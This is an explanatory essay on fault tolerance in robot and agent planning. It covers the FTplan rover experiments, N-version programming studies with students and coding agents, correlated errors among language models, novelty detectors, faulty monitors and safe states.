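Suppose the rover's first model lacks the rule about the transmission window, its second model is correct, and there is no plan analyser. The first planner has the rover transmit at minute 25. No acknowledgement has arrived by minute 35, so FTplan switches to the second planner. The rover has 2 units left but is still in sunlight, so it recharges until minute 65, transmits again and is home at minute 95, only five minutes later than under the correct plan.

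The first planner could equally have returned a plan to drive home and transmit there at minute 75, since both plans finish at minute 85. The window closes at minute 80, in the middle of the transmission. When FTplan detects the failure, no model can produce a plan that works, because the orbiter has gone. The fault and the detectors are the same in both cases, so whether the rover recovers depends on which of the two equally fast plans the first planner happened to return. A plan analyser would have rejected either plan before the rover moved.

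### The experiment with damaged models

To test FTplan, the group compared two simulated rovers. One used a single mature model, which had already controlled a real robot indoors and outdoors. The other had both that model and the newer one with named places, and FTplan switched between them.

The researchers then introduced 28 faults into the mature model on both rovers, using a tool that makes small changes to code. They tested each fault in four worlds with increasingly awkward obstacles and on four increasingly demanding missions. They ran each of the 16 combinations three times, because small differences in timing between the software components could change the outcome even without a fault. That makes 48 runs per fault and 1,344 in total for each rover, which would take almost 19 days without a break at about 20 minutes per run. Powell and colleagues acknowledge that three repetitions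 are too few for statistical conclusions about any single combination.

With faults present, the rover with two models missed fewer photographs, transmissions and returns to base than the rover with one. It also had 41% fewer failed missions in the three simpler worlds and 29% fewer across all four. Powell and colleagues counted a mission as failed if the rover missed even one goal, so many of the failed missions may have been mostly successful. The hardest world probably lowered the overall improvement because even a planner without injected faults often found no plan there.

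*Fault tolerant planning* does not specify whether the percentages are relative reductions or percentage points. If the rover with one model had failed 60% of its missions, a relative reduction of 41% would lower the failure rate to about 35%, while a reduction of 41 percentage points would lower it to 19%. The paper also reports that fault tolerance had no significant effect on performance.

The rover with two models and an injected fault still did worse than a rover with one undamaged model. The prototype had a watchdog, a plan failure detector and a goal checker, but no plan analyser, which the group considered a separate research topic. Without one, the prototype could detect a wrong plan only after part of it had failed, and by then some goals could be out of reach, such as the transmission at minute 75. A second model can provide a better plan from the current situation, but the time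 and charge used by the first plan are lost.

### Versions that share faults

The researchers damaged only one of the two models, so the experiment did not test what happens when both contain the same mistake. If the developers of both models had assumed that a shaded rock was in sunlight, FTplan would switch from one model to the other and get another plan that relied on recharging at that rock.

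The best-known evidence that separate developers make the same mistakes is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. In their experiment, 27 students at two universities wrote the same program without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million random inputs.

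At least two program versions failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those tests. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but can give a different result when a computer rounds the numbers. Others tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of 0 degrees and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson blamed neither mistake on the specification, which they had already corrected after an earlier experiment. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same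 places.

The students' programs were small, and Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not apply to other software. They concluded that using several versions may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, but not that it is useless.

### How much diversity helps

Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, argued that several versions are still more reliable than one good one, and cost-effective in the long run. Data from the 1986 experiment support the reliability claim. According to Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, a single version failed on average about 698 times in a million tests, while three versions with majority voting failed about 37 times, a 19-fold improvement. If the versions had failed independently, the improvement would have been roughly 600-fold, as estimated from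 their individual failure rates. Shared faults therefore removed most of the theoretical benefit, but the remaining improvement was still substantial.

A developer can expect voting to help but can't responsibly predict by how much. Littlewood and colleagues imitated better development by removing the worst versions from the data one by one. The improvement from voting fell to a factor of 7 after four removals and rose to a factor of 92 after 15. In another experiment, with 20 versions and various simulated sensor failures, the factor ranged from 2 to 64 and tended to be smaller when the versions were more reliable.

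Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently at the extremely low failure rates required of the most critical systems. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that two programs fail together less than once in a billion hours would take about three billion hours of testing without a joint failure.

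Extra versions also cost more money. Powell and colleagues cite observations of a real fault-tolerant system that cost 42% to 71% more to develop than a single version would have, not counting the requirements. They mention a cheaper alternative called data diversity, which reruns the same program on slightly altered inputs. This suits faults triggered by a rare combination of values, such as the Remote Agent bug that depended on three quantities at once. Asking for a plan that starts a minute later might avoid such a bug, but it would not supply a missing action or precondition, because the model would be the same.

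Deliberately designing domain models to differ seems more promising than just hiring a second team. If one model uses named places and the other uses coordinates, they are unlikely to contain the same mistake in calculating a position. This does not protect against a mistake in the mission description that both teams received.

### Whether separately trained models fail independently

Language models have made extra versions easier to produce, so researchers can now repeat the old experiments with coding agents in place of students. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to five agents running 23 language models. Each combination wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 resulting versions, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

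| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Tests on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
| Average failures per million tests, one version | 698 | 387 |
| Average failures per million tests, three versions voting | 37 | 131 |

The agents' programs were more reliable individually than the students', but voting improved them only about threefold on average. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. The rest averaged about 416 failures each, more than the average for a single version. Voting therefore removed every failure in some groups and did almost nothing in others, as one would expect if many of the programs shared the same few faults.

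Changing the programming language made hardly any difference to the shared failures. Shape of Code counted them within each language and found 426 for Pascal and 424 each for Python and Rust. Since there were only 429 in total, at least 416 inputs must have caused two or more programs to fail in each of the three languages.

Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to especially hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson found no ambiguity behind theirs. When the specification is ambiguous, an agent may interpret it differently from the reference program, and the test counts this as the agent's failure even if its interpretation is reasonable. The effect could still be serious in a real system, because the vote would reinforce an interpretation that the customer did not intend.

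The agents' programs are ordinary code, so this experiment tests how models make mistakes when they write software. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined models' own answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

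Some agreement beyond random choice is to be expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and a few of the official answers may be wrong. But this doesn't make the models safer to combine, since a vote fails whatever the reason for the agreement. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, but the trend gives little reason to expect today's stronger models to fail more independently.

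This also makes the common practice of having one language model check another less reliable. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. A model that reviews an agent's notes could miss a false assumption for the same reason.

There is less direct evidence for robots and cars. The four strongest driving models in the *Fail2Drive* tests all failed when a wall blocked the road, so a car that ran all four and took a vote would probably have failed too. Combining separately trained models can still be useful, but developers need to measure how often the models fail on the same inputs, because coming from different companies is poor evidence that they fail independently.

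### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If other models are likely to make the same mistake on an unfamiliar input, the system can instead detect that the input is unfamiliar. A detector scores how much each input differs from the training data, based for example on the network's confidence or the distance to the nearest training examples. It raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

Researchers often compare such detectors by setting the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, then counting how many unfamiliar ones also pass. This is convenient for comparing methods, but it allows far too many false alarms for a vehicle. At ten images per second, a 5% false-alarm rate means one false alarm every two seconds on average. To average one per hour, the detector could wrongly flag only one familiar image in 36,000.

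Unfamiliar situations are harder to detect reliably because they are rare. Suppose that one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and that a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of familiar scenes. Out of a million scenes, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 9,999, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct. A stricter threshold might reduce the false alarms to 100 and the correct ones to 60. More than a third of the alarms would then be correct, but the detector would miss 40 unfamiliar scenes instead of 10.

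A car can't brake hard for alarms that are wrong 99% of the time, but it could respond to them mildly. If one unfamiliar scene in 100 is dangerous and harm is rated at 100,000, as in the earlier stopping example, each alarm from the looser detector represents an expected harm of about 9. This does not justify a stop, rated at 100, but it does justify slowing down, rated at 2, if that prevents at least a quarter of the harm. Waymo's cars now respond similarly when they may be in a construction zone. However, slowing down is not enough for every hazard, as the flooded road in San Antonio showed.

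Detectors of this kind also systematically miss some faults. One that uses the network's own representations will miss a sofa that the network represents like a vehicle. It will also miss wheelchair users whom annotators labelled as bicycles in thousands of training images, because such images are familiar to the network, which learned the wrong label from them. An outdated record in an agent's memory may also look ordinary.

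### When the monitor is wrong

Every check relies on knowledge of what is normal or allowed, and that knowledge can have the same kinds of fault as the planner's. A plan analyser can lack a precondition, a watchdog can have a badly chosen limit, and a safety bag can use a false position. Hakuto-R's filter rejected correct altitude readings because it contained a wrong assumption about terrain. Without the filter, that landing might have succeeded.

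Independence also matters for checks made during operation. Powell and colleagues note that when a system tests a program's result and switches to another version if the test fails, the main causes of failure are faults that the versions share with each other or with the test. If the same engineer writes a rover's domain model and its plan analyser, and doesn't know that the antenna must cool for ten minutes between transmissions, the analyser won't detect plans that leave out the cooling time.

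Monitors are usually kept simple to guard against faults in their own knowledge. A rule that the rover must never transmit outside the window takes one line, and engineers can check it much more thoroughly than a planner. However, a simple monitor detects only simple problems. Adding knowledge lets it detect more, but also creates more places for a fault and more ways to block a correct action.

A monitor should probably rely on different evidence from the planner, not just different code. The orbiter's acknowledgement, for example, comes from outside the rover and does not depend on the rover's model. A second program that reads the same battery gauge adds much less. StateWise worked well for a similar reason, since it checked the branch's actual status instead of another note in the agent's memory.

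### When there is no safe state

When every planner has failed, FTplan relies on the robot having a safe state. Railways usually have one. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish system in which two programs control rail traffic around Gothenburg. Its signals turn red whenever the programs disagree, which delays the trains but keeps them from colliding. According to Crestani and colleagues, switching off in a safe state is also the most common outcome for a mobile robot that cannot recover by itself, although it ends the mission. They suggest asking a remote operator for help instead.

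Atkins et al. point out that a mobile robot can slow down to gain time for its decisions, or stop if the route becomes too dangerous, whereas a fully automated aircraft has to respond within strict time limits. Aircraft designers therefore try to preserve some form of control. On the Airbus A310, two programs operate the wing slats and flaps, and the system disconnects if they continue to disagree. This is acceptable because the crew can land safely without it. On the A320, the pilots still have a limited manual backup if every flight control computer fails. An aircraft without a pilot on board would need another automatic system as its backup, which would rely on its own knowledge and could also have faults.

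A car on a freeway can stop, but a stationary car in a live lane is a hazard to everyone behind it. Reaching the shoulder is safer but takes several more seconds of driving, and at 65 mph the car covers 29 metres every second. To get there, it needs reliable information about where the lanes are, what is beside it and whether the shoulder is clear. If a faulty map or a failed sensor triggered the alarm, that information may be unreliable. Cruise's taxi dragged a woman while pulling over because both its classification of the impact and its map were wrong.

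Planning the stop in advance can reduce this dependence. While everything appears to be working, the car can keep a short escape path ready and follow it if the main planner fails. The path stays valid for only a few seconds because other vehicles move, and it is only as good as the knowledge the car had when planning it. This helps if the planner crashes or a sensor suddenly goes blank, but not if the map was already wrong.

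Software agents can usually stop safely before an action, but not always in the middle of one. An agent that pauses before a force push does no damage, but one that stops halfway through moving a company's records to a new database may leave some records in both places and others in neither. Developers can avoid this by having the agent make the whole change on a copy and switch over at the end, which keeps the old database intact as a safe state until then.
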